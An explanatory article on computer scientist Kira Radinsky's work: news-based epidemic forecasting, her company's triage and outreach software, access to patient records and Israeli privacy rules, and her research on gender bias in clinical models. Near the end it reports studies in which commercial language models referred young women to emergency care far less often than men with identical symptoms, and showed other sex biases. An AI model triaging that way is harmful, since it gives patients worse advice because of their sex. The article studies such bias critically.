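# Kira Radinsky's public views on AI in medicine, patient data and clinical regulation

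## Who is Kira Radinsky, and why does she want AI in medicine?

Kira Radinsky, born in Kyiv in 1986, is an Israeli computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on prediction. She is a founder and the chief technology officer of Diagnostic Robotics, a company that sells AI software to health insurers and medical providers, and a visiting professor at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. She drew press attention in 2013, when she and a Microsoft researcher published a method for forecasting epidemics and riots from old newspapers. Since then she has turned to medicine, where she looks for patterns in patients' records. She argues in talks and interviews that software should do much of a health system's routine work.

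Radinsky has used predictive models in both parts of her career. These are programs that learn from past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Her early models learned from news stories, while her medical models learn largely from insurance claims and electronic health records (digital files of patients' diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and visits).

Radinsky entered the Technion at 15 and earned three degrees there, according to the Technion's *MIT top 35 Innovator*. During her doctorate, she interned for three months at Microsoft Research, where she worked with Eric Horvitz, a co-director of the Redmond laboratory. She then founded SalesPredict with Yaron Zakai-Or. The company's models estimated which sales leads a business should pursue. eBay bought SalesPredict in 2016 and made her its chief scientist in Israel, a post she left in 2019.

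Radinsky founded Diagnostic Robotics in 2017 with Yonatan Amir, a Technion economics graduate, and Moshe Shoham, a Technion engineer whose earlier company, Mazor Robotics, made surgical robots. Globes, in *Digital health co Diagnostic Robotics raises $24m* (2019), called her chairwoman, and by 2022 she was chief executive. The company's current leadership page, *Health plan operators and world-class AI scientists*, lists her as founder and chief technology officer. The chief executive is now Nigel Ohrenstein, who comes from the American insurance and health-services business. Radinsky is also a co-founder of Mana.bio, a drug-delivery company, and a director of Nebius, which provides computing infrastructure for AI. She has a commercial interest in what she says about medical AI, since Diagnostic Robotics sells the kind of software she recommends.

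### Forecasting from old news

*Mining the Web to Predict Future Events* (Radinsky and Horvitz, 2013) gives a full account of the method that made her well known. The method was designed to estimate the probability that a report of one event, such as a cholera outbreak, will follow a report of another, such as a flood. Calculating this for every pair of events and every interval of time would take far too much computation, so the researchers considered only events that belonged to the same running story.

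To find those stories, they compared the wording of articles in the *New York Times* archive from 1986 to 2007, giving more weight to rarer words. For each article, the program picked out the 50 most similar ones. It linked two of them if they appeared close together in time (14 days worked best) or if the later one mentioned the date of the earlier. On a set of articles that people had already sorted into stories by hand, only 34% of those the program put into a chain belonged there. The researchers then added a preference for chains in which the set of people, places and organisations grows slowly. This raised the share to 70%, but the program missed more articles that did belong.

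Next, the program added facts to the events from Wikipedia and other web sources, such as a country's population density, gross domestic product and share of area under water. The archive contained only 33 mentions of a cholera outbreak in Rwanda and did not mention the Comoros at all, which was too little to learn from. So the program tried replacing "Rwanda" with "country in Africa", and kept the broader category only where it improved predictions on the training data.

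What remained was counting. For each feature of the earlier event (a word in the article, a fact about the country) the program counted how often the later event followed in the same story, and it combined the results by multiplication:

P(later event | earlier event) ∝ P(later event | feature 1) × P(later event | feature 2) × …

This assumes the features are independent, which Radinsky and Horvitz call naive. The features are actually related, since poor countries also tend to differ from rich ones in population and geography. The program issued a forecast whenever it calculated that the probability of the later event was above 50%.

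Cholera is their main example. In February 2006 the newspaper reported a severe drought in Africa. Storms and floods followed in January 2007, and reports of cholera in Angola came four days after the flood stories. Given these reports, the program issued one alert at the drought, nearly a year before the cholera, and another at the storms. It had picked up the pattern from places such as Bangladesh, where reports of cholera followed 84% of the droughts examined. (Some of the Bangladeshi reports that the paper quotes date from 1975 and 1983, although it describes its archive as starting in 1986.) The program issued no alert for a 1989 drought in New York City. It had found that drought leads to cholera mainly in crowded places near water in poor countries.

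Refinery29 (2013) quotes Radinsky as calling the risk of cholera "huge" in the weeks after a storm that follows a drought by two years, especially in poor countries where clean water is scarce. In the paper, the estimated probability of cholera was 67% after a flood in Rwanda, but 16% after a flood in any country with more than 5% of its area under water and a population density above 100. These estimates leave out any earlier drought, which would presumably raise them, but "huge" describes the risk in Rwanda and Bangladesh better than the risk in poor countries in general.

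The most often repeated example is Cuba's 2012 cholera outbreak, the country's first in 130 years. *MIT Technology Review*, in an award citation that the Technion reprints, wrote that Radinsky's software had predicted it months earlier from the same pattern, floods about a year after a drought. The Times of Israel, in *Israeli 'web prophet' maps the past to predict the future* (2013), describes a dry 2011, heavy rain from the middle of 2012, flooding that Hurricane Sandy made worse in October, and infections that rose with the flooding. The newspaper mistakenly credits the forecast to Radinsky and Horvitz's 2013 paper, which does not mention Cuba and uses test data that stop in 2007. Diagnostic Robotics still makes the claim on its website, in *From global predictions to giving healthcare its time back*. Neither the citation nor the website gives the date of the alert, the probability attached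 to it, or the number of other countries the software flagged in the same period. The forecast may have been good, but this evidence is not enough to judge it.

The paper's tests are stronger evidence. Radinsky and Horvitz set aside the decade from 1998 to 2007 for testing, gave the program the first event of each story and checked its forecasts against what the newspaper later reported. Precision is the share of forecasts that came true, and recall is the share of actual events that the program forecast. The last column shows the precision of a simple method that used only how often each kind of event occurs.

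| Event | Precision | Recall | Precision from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 83% | 81% | 59% |
| Disease outbreaks | 61% | 33% | 13% |
| Riots | 91% | 51% | 50% |

The paper's introduction puts the program's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, at 70% to 90%. MIT Technology Review gave the same range in 2013 for disease, violence and deaths together. The range is wrong for disease, because about four in ten outbreak alerts were false. The program also missed two outbreaks in three. It still did far better than the crude method it was compared with, and adding facts and categories to the news text raised its precision for disease from 44%.

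Half the disease alerts came within 12 days of the reported outbreak, but the average lead was 273 days, so some must have come very early. Where cholera returns every few years, an alert that far ahead can come true by luck. Horvitz told MIT Technology Review that a more refined version could assist experts at aid agencies. That role seems about right, since the tool misses most outbreaks.

### The case for AI in medicine

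Radinsky explained why she changed fields in CTech's *Being an entrepreneur is like jumping off a cliff* (2022). Looking back on her early forecasts, she said that "predicting something you can actually do something about is so much better". Cholera already met that test better than riots, which are harder to do anything about. It kills more than half of untreated patients but fewer than 1% of those who get fluids promptly, so a week's warning is useful. She told CTech that she had always wanted to work in health care but knew nothing about it until she met the physician Varda Shalev and began to learn its language. She also helped to found a medical research institute at Maccabi, one of the four health funds that insure and treat nearly all residents of Israel.

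Radinsky's argument for medical AI starts with waiting times in emergency departments. She made it in November 2022 at Tech TLV, a conference held by the newspaper *Calcalist*, and two reports of her remarks give different numbers. CTech's *Kira Radinsky* (2022) quotes her as saying that the average wait is 3.6 hours and "it's soon going to be eight hours or more". The headline of the Technion's *Kira Radinsky* (2022) has her predicting that the wait will rise from three hours to six in ten years. Six hours by 2032 would mean growth of about 7% a year, while eight hours "soon" would be a much faster increase. Neither report names a country or a source, or makes clear whether the wait ends when a doctor first sees the patient or when treatment is over. Hospital statistics from the years since cannot confirm or refute either forecast until we know which wait she meant.

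She then argues that many people in the queue need not be there. She told CTech her team had learned that 70% of people in American emergency rooms "shouldn't have been there in the first place", but gave no source. *ClearED*, a page from the Texas medical centre UT Southwestern about its rival triage tool, puts American emergency visits at about 140 million a year and describes many of them as minor cases that could go elsewhere. This supports her claim that many visits are unnecessary, but not the 70% figure, which would mean about 98 million such visits a year. UT Southwestern, like Radinsky, also has a tool to promote.

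Radinsky's argument depends partly on which emergency visits count as unnecessary. A man with chest pain who goes home with a diagnosis of heartburn didn't need an emergency department, but neither he nor his family doctor could have known that beforehand. A program that keeps such people away must not also turn away the few who are having a heart attack. If waits grow because hospitals lack beds or nurses, diverting minor cases will shorten them less than she suggests.

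Her remedy is better triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. The Technion (2021), summarising an interview in the newspaper *Maariv*, reported her view that the initial screening of patients is the key to relieving the health system. At the conference a year later, she described working with nurses' call centres to direct callers to the right kind of care before they set out for a hospital.

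Her last argument concerns doctors' time. The Technion quotes her as saying that the company has built systems that interview patients and identify which tests they need, so that the family doctor can deal with "relationships and diagnosis". This division of labour is appealing but less clear than it sounds, because choosing the questions and tests is a good part of making a diagnosis. The company's first product also went beyond choosing questions and tests.

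### From the emergency room to the insurer

That first product, built for hospitals, helped emergency doctors decide which patients to see first and what might be wrong with them, Globes reported in 2019. The company planned to forecast the load on whole hospitals next. Two health funds, Leumit and Meuhedet, and two large hospitals, Rambam in Haifa and Soroka in Beersheba, had installed the technology. Asked how well it worked, Radinsky cited an AUC of 86% for diagnostic support and said that clinical trials were under way. The AUC measures how reliably a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it; guessing would score 50%.

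This kind of software, called clinical decision support, gives a clinician a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. The early system did not entirely fit that definition. *Emergency Room Robotics Startup Raises $24 Million* (Ravet, 2019) reports that doctors received a set of diagnostic recommendations, but patients also received a preliminary diagnosis based on their answers to questions.

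The company probably never had a robot. Ravet wrote that it "develops robots" to assess how urgent each case is, but Globes explained the same day that the technology involved no hardware and that the name referred to a similarity between the company's algorithms and those that run robots. So the later change was in the company's customers and tasks.

In 2020 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, agreed to use the company's triage software, as CTech reported in *Diagnostic Robotics partners with Mayo Clinic to implement AI-based triage tools*. John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic now sits on the company's board. Radinsky told CTech that work in the United States persuaded the team that the problem was in primary care, before patients reached a hospital. The company then built a system that searches insurance claims and records of doctors' visits for patients whose health is getting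 worse. She said its purpose was to "identify patients we can save" and called this triage as well. That stretches the word considerably, since these patients have not asked for help; the software picks them out and someone contacts them.

In 2026 Diagnostic Robotics calls itself a "Healthcare AI Operations Company" and sells three products to health plans (American insurers), medical providers and care-management organisations. The Predictive Engine selects the people to contact. Maxine is a voice agent that phones them and answers their calls. In examples on the company's product page, Maxine offers a patient a home screening kit for bowel cancer, confirms that a plan covers a procedure, and passes a worrying call to a nurse. Ops Agents handles preparation and routine work for the customer's staff.

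The company still promises to give experts more time, with AI that works alongside expert teams and "never instead of them". Radinsky's 2022 talk featured a family doctor, but the experts the company now has in mind are not mainly doctors. Diagnostic Robotics' *More time for your experts. Better care for your members*, addressed to insurers, lists utilisation management first among the teams the company will help. These employees review whether a treatment is necessary and whether the plan will pay for it.

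## What does she say about access to patient data and privacy?

Radinsky wants large collections of patient records so that software can learn what usually happens next. In Forbes Israel's *Diagnostic Robotics* (2021), she said that her company had "received access to several billion past medical visits" and had used them to build its triage tools. As an example, she imagined having lower belly pain on a day full of video calls. While she books an appointment, the app asks her questions and gives the doctor a probability that she has a urinary tract infection. Her health fund decides how high that probability must be for it to send her for a urine test, or for a doctor to check the result within three hours and approve antibiotics remotely.

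She also wants software to have access to medical records so that it can look for patients whose health is declining. Her reason, she told Forbes Israel, is that a family doctor with more than 2,000 patients cannot efficiently monitor them all. *How to combine scientific experiments with algorithmics and intelligence Artificial* (2023), the Technion's notice of her interview with *Calcalist*, quotes her on using patients' files to decide when a doctor should offer a "pro-active appointment".

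In her academic research, she instead uses records for drug repurposing, which means finding a new medical use for a drug already approved for another.

### New uses for old drugs

Radinsky wrote *Separating Wheat from Chaff* (2019) with Galia Nordon of the Technion, Eric Horvitz, and Gideon Koren and Varda Shalev of Maccabi's research institute. They wrote that a new drug takes more than 14 years and $2–3 billion to develop. An approved drug has already passed safety studies, so developing a new use for it should be cheaper and faster. Viagra, for instance, began as a drug for high blood pressure and angina. Doctors often start looking for a new use when they notice that a few patients on an unrelated drug are doing unusually well. The researchers wanted a program to detect such cases across a whole health fund.

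Maccabi gave the researchers the records of more than 1.5 million people over more than ten years, including their purchases at its pharmacies. The researchers sorted the drugs into 286 groups. They studied 30,705 patients who were starting treatment for hypertension (high blood pressure) for the first time, and counted the treatment as a success if blood pressure fell below 140/90 within 90 days, which happened for 40% of patients. They also studied 15,893 patients with type 2 diabetes. For these patients, success meant scoring below 6.5 on HbA1c, a test of average blood sugar, between 90 and 365 days after diagnosis, and 53% achieved it.

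They then looked for other drugs that the successful patients had been taking. A simple comparison produced absurd results. Patients who bought bandages, which don't lower blood pressure, had a success rate of 43%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about five times in a billion. The researchers suggest that people who buy bandages may be more physically active and so injure themselves more often. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome and creates a misleading link between them.

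To deal with it, the program matched the buyers of each drug group with people who had not bought the drug but were similar in age, sex, weight and body mass index, then compared the two groups' success rates. It dropped the drug if it could not find a good match. Some of 286 drug groups will look effective by luck, so the program also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowers a 5% threshold to about 0.02%. The bandage result would have passed even the lower threshold, so the matching must have removed it.

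The program next searched the medical literature for a biological explanation. It used a network of statements that other software had extracted from PubMed, a database of more than 27 million biomedical publications. Each link joins two terms, and the program looked for short chains of links from the drug to the disease. One chain ran from statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) through a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete sodium to blood pressure, which is a plausible mechanism. Another ran from statins through "vitamins" and "United States" to blood pressure, so the researchers excluded chains that contained very general terms. *Mining electronic health records and the web for drug repurposing* (Radinsky, 2017), presented at a data-science conference in Singapore, describes a system that used Wikipedia to filter out false leads.

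The table shows how many drug groups remained at each stage. The simple comparison counts every group whose success rate differed from the average by at least three percentage points.

| Condition | Simple comparison | After matching and correction | After literature search | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 70 | 2 | 2 | Statins; proton-pump inhibitors (for stomach acid) |
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 | 1 | 1 | Alpha blockers (for enlarged prostate) |

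The literature search, the most original part of the method, removed nothing. Nordon and colleagues conclude that the chains of explanation "help eliminate spurious correlations", but in both tests the statistical analysis had already eliminated them. The search may also find chains too easily to eliminate much. It found more than 42,000 between statins and blood pressure, even after the program had filtered out the general terms, so it might well find some for something irrelevant, such as bandages. The chains did help to persuade medical experts, who were wary of the result for proton-pump inhibitors but became less so when they saw the chains and a small published trial.

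The abstract overstates what the researchers did and found. In it, they say they verified their results "by prospective clinical trials on hypertension", but they describe no trial of their own. They explain that a full trial would be long and expensive, so they relied on experts' opinions and on small trials that others had published. They also call the drug families "previously unknown" in the abstract, yet the experts readily accepted statins because a large body of research already linked them to lower blood pressure. Rediscovering a known effect is a good sign that the method works. The findings on the other two drugs are leads that still need trials. Because the study matched people on four traits, there could still be considerable confounding. For example, people who take a statin every day may also be more likely to remember their blood-pressure tablets.

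### Whose records, and how many

Maccabi's researchers were already using the system when the paper came out. The team published its code but withheld the patient data "for legal reasons", so outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same patients.

Radinsky had a role at Maccabi as well as a research partnership with it. Nebius, in its biography of her as a director, lists a past seat on the board of the Maccabi Health Care Data Science Institute, and the Technion lists one at the "Maccabi Research Institute", probably the same body. Neither source gives dates or suggests that Maccabi's records went to her company. Forbes Israel names two health funds among the company's clients, Clalit and Leumit, but not Maccabi.

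The amount of data the company itself has is harder to establish. In 2020, when it announced its work with the Mayo Clinic, the company said in a background note carried by HIT Consultant that it had trained its software on more than 27 million patient visits. A year later Radinsky spoke of several billion visits. In November 2022, according to the Technion, she said "we collected more than a hundred million encounters with family doctors". As of December 2026, Diagnostic Robotics advertises 60 billion insurance claims, 76 million medical records and 5 million emergency visits.

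These figures count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they don't show steady growth. Israel has about ten million people, so three billion visits would be 300 per person, and most of the visits must come from other countries. American insurers are the most likely source, though the company does not say which organisations supplied which data.

According to Forbes Israel, the company's staff stressed that the information was anonymous. This can be true of only part of the company's work. A model can learn from records without names, but a system that selects patients for proactive appointments must identify them so that somebody can call them. Anonymity protects the people whose past records trained the model, but not the people the model is later used on. Forbes Israel wrote that most of the 100 million patients who benefit from the technology "are not even aware of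 it".

The company also says on its website that it complies with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. This is a real obligation, but it doesn't show that patients consented, because HIPAA lets hospitals and insurers share records with contractors for many purposes without asking the patient.

Access on this scale is a commercial advantage, and Radinsky has criticised that kind of advantage elsewhere. MediaPost's *How Data Lords Threaten The Economy* quotes her 2015 *Harvard Business Review* article, which argued that when an established company holds vast amounts of proprietary data, "overall industry competitiveness suffers". She named Google as one of the worst offenders. As MediaPost reports it, her argument is about technology companies. Applying it to medicine is an inference, but it fits, because four health funds hold the records of nearly every Israeli and a start-up that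 they turn away cannot collect ten years of medical history by itself. The obvious remedy for a data monopoly is to give more companies the data, but that is already delicate with search queries and would multiply the privacy risk with psychiatric records.

### Consent and the Israeli rules

Radinsky has discussed what medical records can do, but no statement by her has been found, in Hebrew or English, on patient consent, de-identification (removing the details that identify a patient), data sharing between health funds and companies, or who should profit. She may have discussed these topics in the full *Calcalist* interview or in a 2021 podcast for the Israeli broadcaster Kan. The Technion's notice of the podcast, *Kan Podcast* (2021), mentions epidemics, coups and genocide but not medical records.

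Her drug-repurposing paper does not mention consent, ethics approval or de-identification either. Such omissions were common at the time. Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, examined early medical studies based on big data and found that many did not mention consent. Others cited an ethics committee's approval, and some explained that the data were de-identified. He recalls this in *Medical Data and Privacy in a Complex Technological Setting* (2026), which argues in detail for stronger privacy protection.

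Israeli law allows some research on patient records without the patients' consent. The Patient's Rights Law of 1996 lets a medical institution share information for research if it reveals no identifying details. A January 2018 health ministry circular sets out the procedure for "secondary use", which means using records for something other than the care that produced them. A subcommittee of the hospital's or health fund's research ethics committee must approve the study. Each patient must give free and informed consent if the records identify patients or could do so, but the subcommittee can waive consent if the institution has properly de-identified the records.

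Two newer laws strengthen patients' position without closing that route. An amendment to the Privacy Protection Law, in force since 2025, defines personal information as information about anyone identified or identifiable, treats medical information as especially sensitive, and requires health funds and hospitals to appoint a privacy officer. A 2024 law on data portability lets patients have their records sent from one provider to another, for example when they change health funds, and requires their consent, which they can withdraw. That law concerns the patient's own care and gives patients no general say over research or commercial use.

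So a great deal depends on whether de-identification works. Birnhack doubts it, and his best example is Timna, the health ministry's research platform. Its file on psychiatric admissions goes back to 1950. The file replaces each patient's identity number with a code, but it includes date of birth, address, religion, marital status, years of schooling, diagnoses, drug use and suicide attempts. Birnhack thinks that anyone with the motive and the technical skill, or the money to hire it, could work out who a patient is. He reports no case of this happening, and the ministry admits only approved researchers to a secure environment. But it is hard to call such a file anonymous, because a date of birth and a home address would together single out almost anybody.

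Birnhack understands privacy as continuing control over information about oneself. His deeper objection is that patients can lose this control when an institution collects data for treatment and then uses it for something else, even if nobody ever leaks or decodes a record. Patients seldom get to choose. He describes a case in which Maccabi passed anonymous statistical data to a drug company. A court struck out a class action over it in 2015. Leumit now sells synthetic data, which consists of artificial records modelled on real ones.

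People who favour wider access reply that these protections also lead to deaths, because they delay treatments. Nahum Kiryati and colleagues argue in the Hebrew law article *Bodily Property and Deep Learning* (2018) that medical ethics and the laws on privacy and patients' rights have created a bottleneck in research that is vital to remove. They propose a new model for giving researchers access to records, including medical images.

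Radinsky's own research supports them on the need for large datasets. Only about 2% of the 1.5 million people in Maccabi's records met the conditions for the hypertension study. The effects were also small, and a three-point difference is easy to miss in a small group, since success rates in random samples of 1,500 patients varied by about 1.5 percentage points. Asking everyone for consent first would be slow and expensive, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused, which could bias the results. Birnhack concedes these difficulties but points out that Maccabi does ask for consent in advance in one of its research projects, so it is possible.

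This defence of access works better for research than for commerce. Researchers in a drug-repurposing study test hundreds of possibilities that nobody could have listed on a consent form, and they publish what they find. A company that trains a product knows what it is building and who will pay for it, and could tell patients both. The product may also be used far from the patients whose records made it possible. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, offers patients an online health chat made by a company other than Radinsky's. Its explanatory page, *Tool Mechanism & Limitations*, says the chat's algorithms were first trained on the records of two million patients of an Israeli health fund.

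## What has she found about bias in clinical models, and what remedy does she propose?

Radinsky's published work on bias in clinical models mainly concerns women, and she did it with Shunit Agmon, a doctoral student she supervised at the Technion. They argue that medical researchers left women out of clinical trials for decades, and that a predictive model trained on reports of those trials will therefore work less well for women.

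Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2021), in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, give two reasons why women were excluded from clinical trials. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, when a drug for morning sickness caused severe birth defects, researchers kept women who might become pregnant out of early trials. They also worried that the menstrual cycle would complicate the results. American rules have required trials to include women since 1993, but the gap has not closed. Marek Glezerman, who heads sex- and gender-aware medicine at Tel Aviv University, told Gideon Lev of *Haaretz* (2022) that drug companies had welcomed the exclusion because research on men is cheaper and simpler.

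Agmon's example of the harm is zolpidem, a sleeping pill. Women clear it from the body more slowly than men, so a dose that suits a man can leave a woman unfit to drive the next day. She told Haaretz that this came to light more than twenty years after the drug went on sale. Agmon also explains in the Technion's *Mitigating Gender Bias in Clinical Trials* that models based on biased trials "'inherit' their biases, and in some cases even amplify them". Radinsky made the same point to Haaretz.

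Radinsky also told the newspaper that in 95% of trials over many years, the men were mostly white and aged 35 to 45. She gave no source. The age range is hard to believe, since trials of drugs for heart failure or prostate cancer need older men.

Her own paper shows a more uneven picture. The researchers compared women's share of the participants in trials on a disease with their share of the Maccabi patients who had it. Women made up 51% of patients with cirrhosis of the liver but 30% of trial participants. For fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, they made up 56% of patients and 92% of participants. The paper gives figures for 26 heart, autoimmune and commonly misdiagnosed diseases, and women were under-represented in trials on nine and over-represented in trials on 16. These diseases are not a random sample. The comparison may also hide some under-enrolment, because when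 doctors miss a disease in women, women's share of the recorded patients falls.

### Giving more weight to trials with women

The remedy works on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Developers can feed the numbers for a patient's diagnoses into a predictive model. If most of the heart failure patients described in the text are men, the numbers for "heart failure" will mostly reflect the disease as it appears in men.

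Agmon and colleagues collected 16,772 abstracts (summaries of papers) published from 2008 to 2018, all from PubMed, and matched each one to a trial registry that lists how many men and women took part. They replaced medical terms with standard codes, so that two names for one disease would count as the same word, and trained an ordinary embedding on one copy of each abstract. For the second embedding, they copied each abstract according to the number of women in the trial:

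| Women in the trial | Copies of the abstract |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 100 | 10 |
| More than 100 | 20 |

They tried several rules and kept this one because it performed best. The upper limit stops a single huge trial from dominating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two abstracts describe the same heart drug. One links it to coughing in a trial of 200 men and 8 women, and the other links it to dizziness in a trial of 150 men and 150 women. The ordinary embedding counts the two abstracts equally, but under the rule the program reads the first once and the second 20 times, so the numbers for the drug reflect dizziness far more than coughing.

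The rule is based on the number of women in a trial, not their share of the patients, although the Technion's press release says the weights were based on percentages. A third trial with 90 women and no men would get ten copies, half as many as the second trial, in which half the patients were men.

The researchers then compared predictive models that used the two embeddings, first testing how well they predicted whether two diseases tend to occur together in women. The correct answers came from Maccabi's records of more than 2 million patients, and two diseases counted as linked if having either one made the other more likely. The reweighted embedding raised accuracy from 74% to 78% and the AUC (0.5 is chance) from 0.81 to 0.86. It did significantly better on 77 of 265 diseases and worse on two, Alzheimer's disease and gastroenteritis. For lupus, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.80. For polycystic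 ovary syndrome, which only women have, it rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still not much better than chance.

The other two tests used MIMIC-III, a public set of records from more than 40,000 critical-care patients, collected from 2001 to 2012. One model predicted how long a patient would stay in hospital, and the other predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within 30 days. The new embedding improved predictions for both sexes, but more for women. In the intensive-care test, the ordinary embedding had worked less well for women than for men, while the new one worked equally well for both.

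### Why the model keeps a patient's sex

Agmon and colleagues argue that the usual remedy for this kind of bias, removing information about sex from the embedding, doesn't suit medicine, because sex affects which diseases a person is likely to have and what the symptoms look like. Embeddings learned from everyday text also tend to place "engineer" near "man" and "homemaker" near "woman", which isn't useful in software for sorting job applications. *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, a notice from the American medical informatics association AMIA about a talk by Agmon, calls removal "unhelpful" for clinical work.

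In the follow-up paper, *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) tested this. They applied a standard method for removing gender information to a language model trained on medical abstracts. A simple program could tell "masculine" medical words from "feminine" ones 93% of the time before the removal and 37% afterwards. The language model's predictions of hospital stay then became worse than those of a model never trained on medical text.

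This is weaker support for keeping sex in the model than it seems. The researchers acknowledge that stripping out gender may also have damaged other information. The predictive model also received each patient's demographic details separately, including sex in the 2021 study. So the test shows the harm from removing gender from the words for diseases, which is not quite the same as hiding a patient's sex.

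Including a patient's sex can also cause a model to make errors. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three commercial language models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and changed only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 97% of young men to an emergency department but only 7% of young women. GPT-5.4-mini referred 67% of young men and 7% of young women, and Gemini 3.5 Flash referred 23% and 0%. The difference disappeared at age 65.

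The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that is linked to women of childbearing age. For men, they still considered a growth such as a tumour. The models therefore gave women worse advice even though the link they relied on is accurate. Wong recommends assessing urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. Developers could then use a patient's sex for diagnosis, as Radinsky and Agmon want, without letting it lower the urgency. Results from one set of symptoms can't show how common the problem is, but it matters for a company like Radinsky's that has built triage tools.

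### Learning from newer trials

The 2024 paper's own remedy, TeDi-BERT, relies on the fact that trials have come to include more women, and it doesn't require data on how many were in each trial. An earlier study that the paper cites put women's share of participants 11 percentage points below their share of patients before 1993, and 5 points below in 2014–2018.

BERT is a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, and it represents each word with numbers that vary with the sentence. The researchers trained a very small version on abstracts from 2010–2013 and 2016–2018. They trained a second program, the adversary, alongside it to identify from an abstract's numbers whether the abstract was old or new. Each time the adversary identified one correctly, the training process adjusted BERT to make the task harder, so the numbers for old abstracts gradually came to resemble those for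 new ones.

Giving every abstract the same numbers would also defeat the adversary, but the numbers would be useless. So the researchers added a penalty for differing too much from a copy of BERT trained in the ordinary way.

The table shows the results of both methods on the hospital records. A lower error in days and a higher AUC are better.

| Test | Patients | Ordinary → reweighted (2021) | Ordinary → TeDi-BERT (2024) |
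|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay, average error in days | Women | 4.66 → 4.59 | 4.62 → 4.56 |
| Hospital stay, average error in days | Men | 4.64 → 4.60 | 4.60 → 4.54 |
| Return to intensive care or death, AUC | Women | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| Return to intensive care or death, AUC | Men | Smaller gain than for women | 0.64 → 0.66 |

Agmon and colleagues conclude that reducing bias need not make predictions for men less accurate, and their results support this. They also write that TeDi-BERT narrowed the gap between the sexes, but the rounded figures show the same 0.02 advantage for men on both tests before and after. The 2021 method did narrow the gap, but it did not work well when the researchers tried it on BERT.

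### How much the gains matter

The gains are statistically significant but mostly small. For women, reweighting reduced the average error in predicted hospital stay by 0.07 days (less than two hours), leaving an error of more than four and a half days. This seems unlikely to change how a hospital plans its beds. Haaretz reported improvements of about 10%, while the paper's overall figures for women imply improvements of 1.5% to 6%. Radinsky told the newspaper that the algorithm had greatly improved the ability to predict a treatment's effect on women, but the tests covered diagnoses, length of stay and readmission, not treatment effects.

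It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the attention to women. Copying abstracts up to 20 times provides more training text, and counting women favours large trials, which tend to be more reliable. Either could improve predictions for everyone. Two results support this possibility. Men benefited too, which the researchers suggest was because the trials were better run, and the new embedding did better even on diseases where women were already over-represented in trials. The paper's main comparison, with an embedding that used each abstract once, cannot separate these explanations. It is similarly unclear how much of TeDi-BERT's gain came from the attention to women, because much else changed in medicine between 2010 and 2018.

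Both studies judge the models against records of what doctors did. If Maccabi's doctors overlooked heart disease in women, a model that misses it too will score well. An accurate forecast of a woman's hospital stay does not show that she stayed long enough. Sandle (2026) reports in *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* that a review led by the University of St Andrews found a persistent difference in the treatment offered to women and men with comparable conditions. Reweighting trial reports does not correct this difference. The records are also old. The hospital data end in 2012 and Maccabi's in 2016, so the tests do not show how well either method would work on patients treated today.

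Reweighting also cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. For example, if a trial's abstract does not mention that women clear zolpidem more slowly, repeating the abstract 20 times will not add that fact. Agmon and colleagues accept that their method works around the gap, since repeating decades of trials with more women would be impractical.

Glezerman told Haaretz that even a trial with equal numbers of men and women is of little use if the researchers publish only the average result. As a remedy, Radinsky suggested that journals might in future reject papers that do not report results separately for men, women and different races, and that papers might even include data on every participant. Separate results would probably help women more than either algorithm, because they would provide some of the missing facts. Data on individual participants would need more care, since they could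 reveal who took part.

### Other groups and newer models

The team planned to extend the 2021 method to age and ethnic origin. Radinsky gave Haaretz the example of blood-pressure drugs that researchers had tested on young people. She also said Israelis of Ethiopian origin were known to complain less about pain, so their answers in a trial would differ from other people's. She cited no study for this. If she is right, reweighting is the wrong remedy, because extra copies of a trial that under-records a group's pain would repeat the error.

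In the 2024 paper, TeDi-BERT improved predictions of hospital stay in every ethnic group, with an especially large gain for women from minorities. The 2021 method would be harder to extend to ethnicity because it needs a count of each group in each trial. Agmon and colleagues point out that trials may include too few Black women, for example, to train an embedding for them.

Neither paper tests for differences by income, which trial reports seldom include. Poorer patients may also have less information in their records because they get less care. In an unsigned 2022 post on its website, *Improving Algorithm Transparency to Reduce AI Data Bias in Healthcare*, Diagnostic Robotics acknowledges that unequal access to care can bias health data.

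Both of Radinsky's methods were designed for models far smaller than the large language models that doctors and patients now use. These larger models also show sex bias, but the bias varies between models. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should make no difference, and asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for men and women contained different diseases in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this difference is probably chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and the study did not compare two sets of answers about men.

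Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the sex in the care records of 617 older people in London and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Bias can also run against the stereotype. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found that the models it tested diagnosed anorexia less often in female patients than in male ones, although doctors tend to think of it as a women's disease. A hospital therefore needs to test each model it plans to use. Outside medicine, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, found that models that look neutral on standard tests of factual accuracy can still favour one side's framing of the war in Ukraine.

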